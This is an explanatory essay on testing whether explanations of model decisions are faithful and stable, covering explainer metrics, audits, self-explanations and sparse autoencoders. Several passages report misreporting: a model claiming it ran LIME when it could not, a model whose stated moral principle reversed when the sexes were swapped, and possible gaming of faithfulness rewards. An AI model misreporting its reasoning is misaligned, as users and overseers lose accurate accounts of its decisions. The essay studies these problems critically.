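$$PGI = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x')|, \qquad PGU = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x'')|$$

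averaged over random alterations. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. The constant explanation fails at once, since changing the day of the week doesn't affect the applicant's score and changing everything else does.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to a model that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants' movements. The model tracks points on the body, and the explanation scores each point. They tested 160 five-second clips, moving the points by 1% of the infant's height, 50 times per clip, for every $k$ from 1 to 19. Grad-CAM and an older method, CAM, did significantly better than random scores.

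Random scores are an easy comparison to beat, but they were essential because the gaps have no natural scale. The small movements also kept the skeletons realistic, but they reveal only the model's sensitivity to slight changes. A body point that matters only when it moves a lot would therefore look unimportant. The evaluation, which also covered stability, took about 520 hours of computing.

Most ablation tests remove a feature altogether by replacing its value with another. The refused applicant with an income of £20,000 and savings of £60,000 has a score equal to the smaller amount divided by £20,000. If a test removes either amount, the result depends on what replaces it.

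| Replacement values | Change in score when income is replaced | Change in score when savings are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No income, no savings | 1 | 1 |
| £40,000 of each | 1 | 0 |
| £20,000 of income, no savings | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that credits only income looks perfect in the second row and completely wrong in the third. The way the test fills the gaps can also favour one explainer over another. SHAP, for example, has an advantage if the test uses rows from SHAP's own background data.

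Removing features one at a time can also hide the importance of features that can stand in for each other. Suppose a model's score is the larger of income and savings, each divided by £20,000. For an applicant with an income of £20,200 and savings of £20,000, removing income lowers the score by only 0.01, and removing savings has no effect. A validator who stopped there would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the score by 1.01.

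Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If nearly all past applicants had savings equal to their income, replacing one amount with an average produces a combination the model was not trained on, and its output may be arbitrary. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep their images closer to real ones, but they acknowledge that the altered images are still partly implausible and that another choice of patch would give different results.

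Retraining avoids this problem because the altered inputs become part of the new model's training data. Krishna and colleagues describe a test called remove and retrain (ROAR, unrelated to the recourse method of the same name), which trains the model with and without the features that the explanation ranks highest. If accuracy falls sharply without them, the features carried information that the model needed.

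But the retrained model is different from the one being explained. Suppose the lender's model uses only income, and savings are nearly identical to income in the training data. After income is removed, the retrained model uses savings and is just as accurate. The test would count against an explanation that ranked income first, even though that explanation was right about the model that refused the applicant. Remove and retrain is therefore better for finding which features contain information than for checking a letter. Krishna and colleagues add that people often use explainers on models they can't retrain.

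### Planting a shortcut

A validator can test an explainer on a model built with a known flaw. A lender could add a meaningless digit to each training record, make it match whether the borrower repaid, and train a model on those records. The lender would then change the digit on some test records and check whether the decisions change. An explanation of any decision that changes has to include the digit. If no decisions change, the model didn't learn to rely on the digit, and the explainer is correct to omit it.

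Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, using pictures of simple shapes. They added a shortcut that coincided with one class of shape, either a small square, a vertical stripe or noise across the whole picture. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation alone whether the network behind it used the shortcut. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 unseen networks, and a score of 50% means that the explanations contained nothing the classifier could use.

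Integrated gradients and a method that finds influential training examples did best. Both did worse on noise than on the square or stripe. Their scores were highest on pictures that lacked the shortcut but came from the class that normally has it, presumably because a network that relies on the shortcut behaves oddly without it.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that the classifier often picked up information that people couldn't see in the explanations, so their score is closer to an upper limit on what a reader could learn. For a refusal letter, counting how often the planted digit appears among the three listed reasons is more useful. For debugging, the lender could ask engineers who don't know about the digit to find the flaw. A good result applies only to shortcuts about as strong as the planted one, in a model built for the test.

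Some medical images come with another kind of reference answer, an expert's outline of the abnormality. Localization tests measure how much of a saliency map falls inside the outline. They suit maps meant to locate lesions, but they don't test faithfulness. A faithful map of the classifier that relied on a hospital's printed mark would highlight that mark, which is outside the outline. Pellano and colleagues didn't compare their highlighted body points with the movements that trained assessors look for, so their results don't show whether the explanations would make sense to a clinician.

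### The Madagascar audit

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) combine stability and faithfulness in one number, the Trust Score. They tested it on models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar. Their dataset has 253 records, 83 features and four classes, one of which contains only three records. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, then audited SHAP and LIME on 30 test records.

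For stability, they added noise to each record ten times and measured how far the normalized scores moved, with 1 meaning no movement. For faithfulness, they replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and calculated

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the altered record and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They averaged this over $k$ = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82. The Trust Score is the mean of the stability and fidelity terms.

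The fidelity formula gives its best score when the top features have no effect on the prediction. If replacing them leaves the prediction unchanged, the fraction is 0 and $F_k$ is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a value near 1 means the replacement noticeably shifts the prediction, but a few sentences later they correctly say that $F_k$ approaches 1 when even important features barely change the output.

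The error changes which explainer comes out ahead. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's output by 1.6% on average, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's. The corresponding $F_3$ scores were 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP, and the audit presents LIME's high score as evidence that its top three features are important. The reversed scores in the table below are $1 - F_k$, calculated from the audit's published averages, and don't appear in the paper.

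| Model | SHAP, published | LIME, published | SHAP, reversed | LIME, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The neural network's reversed scores are too close, and 30 records too few, to establish that SHAP is better, but they remove the published evidence for preferring LIME. Reversing the fidelity term also undermines the audit's finding that regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, improved the Trust Score for all six pairs of model and explainer. After the reversal, regularization clearly lowers the score for three pairs and hardly changes it for the other three.

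Correcting the formula doesn't fix the Trust Score. An explainer that always lists the same ten features first, none of which the neural network uses, would score about 0.95 under the published formula, well above the audit's best result of 0.871. Under the reversed formula it would still score at least 0.5 because it is perfectly stable, enough to beat both SHAP and LIME on the neural network. Because the score is an average, stability can make up for a false explanation, so a validator should set separate pass marks for stability and faithfulness.

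For some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model a score of zero, which Ralinirina and colleagues call a genuine finding about an overconfident model. But SHAP's scores can all be zero only if the prediction equals the average prediction, and a confident prediction would normally differ from the average. The software may have explained the wrong class, or there may have been another error. Checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average would help to find out. The audit instead added a tiny constant to each score, which turns a row of zeros into an explanation that credits all 83 features equally. If the scores stay at zero when noise is added, that explanation is perfectly stable, which may have contributed to XGBoost with SHAP getting the highest stability result in the audit, 0.978.

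### Testing the faithfulness measure

A trial run with bad explanations would have exposed the reversed formula within minutes. Before relying on any measure of faithfulness, a validator can:

1. Build a simple model whose important features are known, such as a rule that uses three of twenty.
2. Score the correct explanation, the same explanation with its ranking reversed, a constant one and a random one.
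3. Check that the correct explanation comes first by a clear margin, using the same software and settings as in the real test.

Cardozo and colleagues tested their own score in a similar way. They constructed ideal, noisy and purely random explanations, and confirmed that the ideal ones scored best and the random ones scored no better than chance.

Researchers call this meta-evaluation, and similar checks on stability measures have also produced puzzling results. An early study of faithfulness measures, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), concluded that they were unreliable, according to Padmanabhan and colleagues. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) later developed a general procedure called MetaQuantus. In its opening example, two faithfulness measures rank the same three explainers on the same network, and one puts the gradient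 first while the other puts it last.

MetaQuantus tests measures of explanation quality without requiring a known correct explanation. It adds noise to the inputs or the network's weights, at two strengths. Slight noise leaves the predictions unchanged, so a good measure should give similar values and rank the explainers in the same order. Severe noise changes the predictions, so the values should change and get worse. The overall score is the average of these four checks and ranges from 0 to 1.

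The table shows results for two faithfulness measures on ImageNet photographs. Pixel-flipping removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks how the prediction changes. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in the prediction matches the sum of their scores.

| Check | Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Explainers keep their rank after slight input noise | 0.71 | 0.34 |
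| Explainers keep their rank after slight weight noise | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Values get worse after severe weight noise | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Overall result | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Hedström and colleagues compared three explainers in this experiment. If a measure ranked them at random, each would keep its place a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation did no better, even though the noise was too slight to affect the predictions. Using it to choose an explainer for these images would have been almost the same as choosing at random.

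None of the ten measures tested got an overall score of 1, but that score was almost impossible to reach. One of the four checks uses the average p-value from comparing a measure's values before and after slight noise is added. If the noise only moves the values up and down at random, this p-value averages about 0.5, so a measure that did perfectly on the other three checks would get about 0.875 overall.

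The overall result can also hide a serious error, for the same reason that the Trust Score can. If someone programmed pixel-flipping with its direction reversed, as in the Madagascar audit, only the score for whether the values get worse would fall. With weight noise, the overall result would drop from 0.77 to about 0.59, which is still better than the 0.49 for faithfulness correlation. MetaQuantus tests whether a measure behaves consistently, so the trial with known explanations is still necessary to show that it measures the right thing.

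### When explainers disagree

Several explainers can pass all these tests and still give an applicant different reasons. Krishna and colleagues measured how often six explainers disagree on tabular data, news text and photographs. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but explainers from different pairs disagreed strongly. Disagreement was greater on German Credit, which has twenty features, and greater still on text, where most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

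On photographs, agreement between methods varied greatly with the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches of each image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.001.

The two gradient methods disagree because they are defined differently. Suppose a lender measures income in units of £20,000 and calculates an applicant's score by halving her income and subtracting the number of payments she has missed. She earns £20,000 and has never missed a payment. The gradient is 0.5 for income and −1 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Gradient times input gives 0.5 and 0, so income ranks first. Both describe the model correctly, but the gradient shows how one missed payment would change her score, while gradient times input shows how much each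 feature contributes to her current score. No faithfulness measure can determine which of these the applicant needs to know, so the lender has to decide.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. Each person saw five pairs of explanations, and participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time.

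Their reasons had little to do with the model. In a third of the reasons, participants cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in 23% they cited the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In another 32%, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when debugging, because the surprising explanation may be the one that reveals the flaw. One participant noticed that an explanation relied only on sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could indicate bias in the data.

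Fourteen participants had run into such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The study's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners choose arbitrarily or don't know how to choose, refers to 12 of these 14 people. This sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the participants' uncertainty is understandable because some of the measures are unreliable.

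*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its explainers agree, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This could help if it makes the model behave more simply around each applicant, since simple behaviour is easier to describe correctly. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. Gradient times input and integrated gradients agree partly because both multiply by the input, so they would share any error this causes. A lender that trains for agreement would still need to remove features, plant a shortcut and check that the explanations respond.

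## Applying the tests to language models

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads each application as text and writes a decision letter. The input is now a prompt, so a small change may be a rewording instead of an extra £200 in savings. The output is a page of prose instead of one score. The lender can also prompt the model to explain a refusal.

Three kinds of explanation are in use. Token attributions score each token (a word or part of a word) for its effect on the output. Self-explanations are reasons the model writes. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that split the model's internal activity into patterns people can label, such as "mentions of debt".

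### Token attributions and paraphrases

An explainer such as SHAP needs a number to explain. For text, this is usually the log-probability of the output $y$ given the prompt $x$, which is a sum over the output's tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The decision may take up only one token in a 200-token letter, so an attribution for the whole letter mostly explains its style. Explaining only the word "refuse" doesn't fix this if the letter opens with "Unfortunately", because that opening makes a refusal nearly certain and the applicant's debts will seem to have had little effect on it. The lender should therefore make the model state its decision first, then run the attribution on that token.

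*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, a 2026 paper on a new explainer, adapts the input-noise test to text. It adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the tokens and averages how much each token's score varies. It also checks whether the scores stay consistent when a sentence switches between active and passive voice. The second check is more realistic because a noisy vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

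Rewording a prompt can change the answer as well as the explanation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but models switched between right and wrong answers on as many as 23% of questions. Even the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. As with other altered inputs, the validator should compare explanations only when the decision stays the same. Paraphrases also call for three extra steps:

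1. Write several paraphrases of each application and have someone check that the facts are unchanged.
2. Run the original prompt repeatedly to see how often the decision changes without any rewording.
3. Add up the token scores for each fact before comparing explanations.

Step 3 matters because "earns £20,000" and "has an annual income of £20,000" share few words, so comparing the top tokens directly could show a large change even if both explanations rank income first.

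*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests how paraphrasing affects a method that finds which parts of a conversation led a model to give an unsafe response. Rewording the user's messages cut the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.9 to 46.9 for finding the right messages, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for finding the right passages. The test kept the model's replies fixed, so the output to be explained couldn't change. But F1 measures agreement with annotators' labels, so a method could keep the same F1 while picking different wrong messages. A validator should also directly compare the attributions from before and after rewording.

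### Asking the model for its reasons

A self-explanation takes almost no extra computation, because the model writes it along with its answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tests how good these explanations are when a model decides whether two records, such as "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750", describe the same thing. The tests cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, three of them newly made so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

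Each model gave a decision, a score for every feature, and a counterfactual. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, a request to reason step by step, and ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the Kendall correlation between feature rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. In a ranking of five features, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that two of the ten pairs changed order.

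They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 0 and repeated everything five times. The average results varied by less than 5%, but these are only averages, so a lender would still need to do its own rerun test.

To measure faithfulness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the model's F1 score. A small area under the resulting curve means the score dropped quickly. They ran the same tests on three conventional explainers designed for this task.

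| Result | Self-explanations | Conventional explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, scoring whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.10 |
| Area under the curve, scoring single words | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.10 |
| Counterfactuals that changed the decision, whole fields | 63–81% | 82–100% |

Part of this advantage comes from how the conventional explainers work. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the decision changes, so its counterfactuals are bound to succeed. Its feature scores also reflect how often a field must change for the decision to change, which is close to what the faithfulness test measures. But LEMON, which is based on LIME and doesn't search for changed decisions, also did better than the self-explanations. A built-in check that the advice works is a good reason to choose a method for advising applicants.

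Claude's self-explanations seemed much less faithful when its decision was wrong. F1 is a poor measure of faithfulness in those cases, because removing the features that misled a model should make it more accurate, not less. But the conventional explainers showed almost no difference between right and wrong decisions, so the measure may not fully explain the gap.

The self-explanations also disagreed with each other. When the models scored individual words, on average at most 5% of the words they changed in their counterfactuals were among those they had scored highest. Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores, collecting 20 answers from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, although some of its answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". LIME requires many separate runs of the model, which can't happen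 within a single response. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it hadn't run LIME, while Llama's answers varied from record to record.

Conventional explainers take a lot of computation here because every altered input requires another call to the language model. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects self-explanations from the three prompts, keeps the features that appear most often near the top, and runs a conventional explainer on only those features. Ellmer was almost as faithful as the full conventional method. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens according to the paper's results section, but only up to one order fewer according to the abstract.

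Ellmer is a sensible way to save money when the features a model uses appear in its output. If the lender's model relied on applicants' postcodes but they never appeared in its output, Ellmer might never test them. A lender looking for hidden bias should add such features to the search.

Counterfactual self-explanations are easier to repair, because the lender can check each one by running the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne's summary of a 2025 paper, reports that models can't reliably produce good ones. Randl and colleagues (2025) sample many candidates and keep those that change the decision. In *Mind the Gap*, they report that this was 16 times faster than SHAP on average. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of working, nine candidates would give a 96% chance that at least one works.

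### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Both cases in a pair were usually real records, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. With $A$ for the accuracy of these predictions, the measure is

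$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors. By this measure, every model's explanations helped, removing 11% to 37% of errors. But 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

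An explanation can improve predictions without revealing how the model reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes kept 88 to 95% of the original gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's internals. The remaining difference is consistent and suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

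These results are compatible with those of Teofili and colleagues, because a self-explanation can be a useful guide to a model's general behaviour and still list the wrong words for a particular decision. Such an explanation may help an engineer, but a refused applicant needs the right reasons for her own case.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing words is a poor test of self-explanations. Models give different answers to the same prompt, react to trivial changes in wording, and may refuse to answer an unnatural prompt. Repeated runs and realistic paraphrases can reduce these problems. The paper also objects that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. This objection is weaker because an explanation that credits the input would then be wrong, and the paper accepts that the test would show this.

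They recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, but concede that acting on an unfaithful one is unsafe. A doctor can weigh a model's argument for a diagnosis against the evidence, but a loan applicant can't do the same with a claim about why the lender's model rejected her application.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. If the lender's system normally makes decisions without giving reasons, the validator should run each case with and without the request for reasons and check that the decisions match.

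Validators can also test self-explanations by planting a shortcut. They insert a phrase into the application and record whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the phrase. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure based on the correlation between the two. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted phrases change the decision, and the model mentions 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is 0.58. A model couldn't score well by mentioning every phrase, because its mentions would then be unrelated to the effects. The paper also uses this idea as a reward in further training, so developers can try to improve a model's self-explanations. Validators would then need different kinds of phrases from those used in training, since the model may have learned to mention only those kinds.

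### Training sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Inside a language model, each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ a feature, though it is a pattern inside the model, not an item on the application. Another language model usually writes a label for it after reading texts that activate it.

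An autoencoder starts from random weights, so retraining it with a new seed for the same language model is a form of the rerun test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in another. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of 32,768.

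Chance can't explain even these low figures, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. The autoencoders found some of the same structure, but neither produced a complete list of what the model represents. Across nine training runs, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

Features with convincing labels did not always reappear in the second autoencoder. One feature in Pythia had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". The label predicted well which texts activated the feature, but the feature's closest match in the second autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10.

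Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older autoencoder design, which penalizes activity, than with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers should measure consistency routinely, and that TopK autoencoders can reach a consistency score of 0.80. That score is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features match. If 70% of features had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.4, the average would also be about 0.80.

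Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a more detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were usually active less often and tended to detect fragments of words.

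The unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. One autoencoder might represent applicants' finances as income and savings, and another as their sum and difference. Both pairs contain the same information but would produce different explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues built more consistent autoencoders by starting from features that reappeared across many runs, and these reconstructed the activity almost as accurately. A validator could train several autoencoders and use only the labels that recur.

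### Finding plausible features in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the weight-randomization test to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then labelled the features, and the researchers measured how well each label predicted which tokens activated its feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from random and trained networks got similar scores.

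The features of the trained networks may still be correct despite this result. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can correctly find a feature for the word "bank". The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random pattern. The random networks' features also mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as abstract concepts would, but the automated score didn't reflect this difference.

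In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either its directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active, leaving the fixed part at its random starting values. In a third version, called soft-frozen, the directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The table shows results for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

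| Autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Score for editing one fact and leaving others alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders relies heavily on the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. The two fully fixed versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table, although they came close on a test that uses single features to detect concepts such as sentiment.

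Korznikov and colleagues found stronger evidence of a problem when they trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They call their findings a critique of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

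Other users of autoencoders have responded similarly. According to a comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted Heap and colleagues' result but attributed part of it to the automatic labelling. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) proposes judging features without first writing labels. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits a standard set of measures and concludes that researchers should stop using two of them. Better measures would help, but they can't make two different sets of features agree.

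The automated score is still in use. In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* reported a score of 0.866 for a language model designed so that few of its neurons are active at once, and 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Chance would give a score of 0.5. Scoring a random version of the sparse model would show how much of the difference comes from sparsity alone.

### The argument for building interpretability into training

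Guide Labs, which develops language models meant to be interpretable, argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) that all these problems arise because ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions. Such training doesn't require the model's internal patterns to correspond to human concepts or its stated reasons to match its calculations, and it may not teach the model how to respond when a word is missing. Post-hoc methods rely on such properties, so they may work but aren't guaranteed to.

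Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an explanation to count as built in:

- The things it names must be part of the calculation that produces the output.
- It must predict the effect of changing them, within a stated tolerance.
- Training must have prepared the model for those changes.
- The labels must describe them accurately.
- Together they must account for a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation must report the rest.

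Steerling-8B meets the third condition for missing words because its training hides words at random. It passes its output through a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, to meet the first two conditions for concepts. The score for each possible next token is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Its developers report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

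The argument shows that ordinary training does not guarantee reliable post-hoc explanations, but it does not show that they usually fail. A validator can measure, for any model, whether an explanation predicts the effects of changes, and the conventional explainers that Teofili and colleagues tested did well on ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines as evidence against autoencoders, but do not mention that the closest match came from a baseline that was partly trainable. The whole model also does not always have to be trained from scratch. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can prepare a model for missing words, and that their conditions can apply to fine-tuned models with weaker guarantees.

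An exact sum of concepts also explains only the last step of the model's calculation. Suppose a concept labelled "financial stability" lowers the chance of a refusal, and the model calculates it partly from the applicant's postcode. The concept's contribution would be exactly right, but a letter citing financial stability would leave out the use of the postcode. Madsen and colleagues call this problem concept leakage and say that their guarantee covers only specified questions about the model.

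Two retrained versions of a model could refuse the same applicant because of different concepts, even if they share a list of concepts. A lender using an interpretable model would still need to test its labels, paraphrase its prompts and check its explanations after retraining.

### Which tests carry over

| Test | Token attributions | Self-explanations | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation | Unchanged, if the output text is fixed | Sample several answers and compare those with the same decision | Train again with new seeds and match the features |
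| Change the input | Paraphrase, then add up scores by fact | Paraphrase, then compare the reasons given | Paraphrase, then compare the active features |
| Replace the model | Unchanged, for cases with the same decision | Unchanged, for cases with the same decision | Train autoencoders on both models, with several seeds each |
| Randomize the weights | Unchanged | Uninformative, because the model writes gibberish | Also measure how abstract the features are |
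| Check against behaviour | Remove or rewrite facts | Insert phrases, and run the model on every counterfactual | Change a feature's strength and compare with random directions |

The methods for estimating sample sizes still apply, but there is no agreed way to decide whether two free-text explanations give the same reason. "Your outgoings are high" and "you have little left after repayments" might count as one reason or two. Long answers are even harder to compare, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem. Autoencoders on real models can't be checked against the true features, because nobody has a list of them.

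A lender can avoid the first problem by having the model choose its reasons from a fixed list, such as income, debt and credit history. The validator can then compare explanations by top-k overlap and test each reason by changing the corresponding fact in the application.

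## Published protocols, technical standards and regulation

A lender doesn't have to design every test itself. Researchers have published lists of the properties a good explanation should have, and software that measures many of them. Medical researchers, standards bodies, financial supervisors and the European Union have added checklists, guidance and law. Hardly any of this material sets a pass mark, and EU law doesn't require a stability test. A lender could follow all of it and still send the applicant Alice either of two letters with no reason in common, depending on which of her two SHAP runs it used.

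### Lists of properties and software toolkits

The best-known list comes from Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of more than 300 papers that introduced explainers. A third of those papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing heat maps. The list is called Co-12. For a refusal letter, its twelve properties amount to these questions:

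| Property | Question about the letter |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Did the model really use these reasons? |
| Output-completeness | How much of the decision do they account for? |
| Consistency | Do identical cases get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar applicants get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Do the reasons show why the lender refused instead of approving? |
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it names? |
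| Compactness | Is it short enough? |
| Composition | Is the format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it show how certain the model or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit the reader's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know? |
| Controllability | Can the reader adjust it or ask for more? |

In Co-12's terms, the rerun test measures consistency, tests with altered inputs measure continuity, and faithfulness is called correctness. Co-12 has no separate property for whether a reason stays the same after retraining. Coherence is close to plausibility and can conflict with correctness, as it would for the model that used odd and even reference numbers. Adding up results on the twelve properties would hide such conflicts, so a lender should decide beforehand which properties its letters need.

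Two software toolkits measure some of these properties. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) counts 27 measures for feature attributions in Quantus. They fall into six families: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic tests of formal properties such as completeness. OpenXAI has eleven measures, covering faithfulness and stability, and includes datasets and trained models so that researchers can compare explainers under the same conditions. Its measures include the relative stability measures and prediction gaps described earlier, which have the same weaknesses here.

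*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) criticizes OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data and Quantus for having trouble matching explanations to human judgement. The criticism of OpenXAI is only partly fair, since it also includes real datasets such as German Credit. A mismatch with human judgement isn't a fault in a faithfulness measure, because people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful.

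In the most recent systematic review, Dembinsky and colleagues considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full, and kept 362 that proposed a way to measure explanation quality without human subjects. They sorted these proposals into 41 groups and excluded four other measures they judged flawed or irrelevant. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness, but only two measure whether repeated evaluations give the same explanation. The most popular approach, proposed in 119 papers, is to compare explanations with known answers. They warn that this tends to reward plausibility when human annotators supply the answers.

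The review found that few measures come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. It recommends using several complementary measures, varying the settings within reason, and comparing the results with those for naive or random explanations. This is sensible, though beating a random explanation is a low standard for an explanation in a letter to an applicant. The review also didn't test how the measures behave, so a measure's popularity there isn't evidence that it works.

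### Clinical checklists

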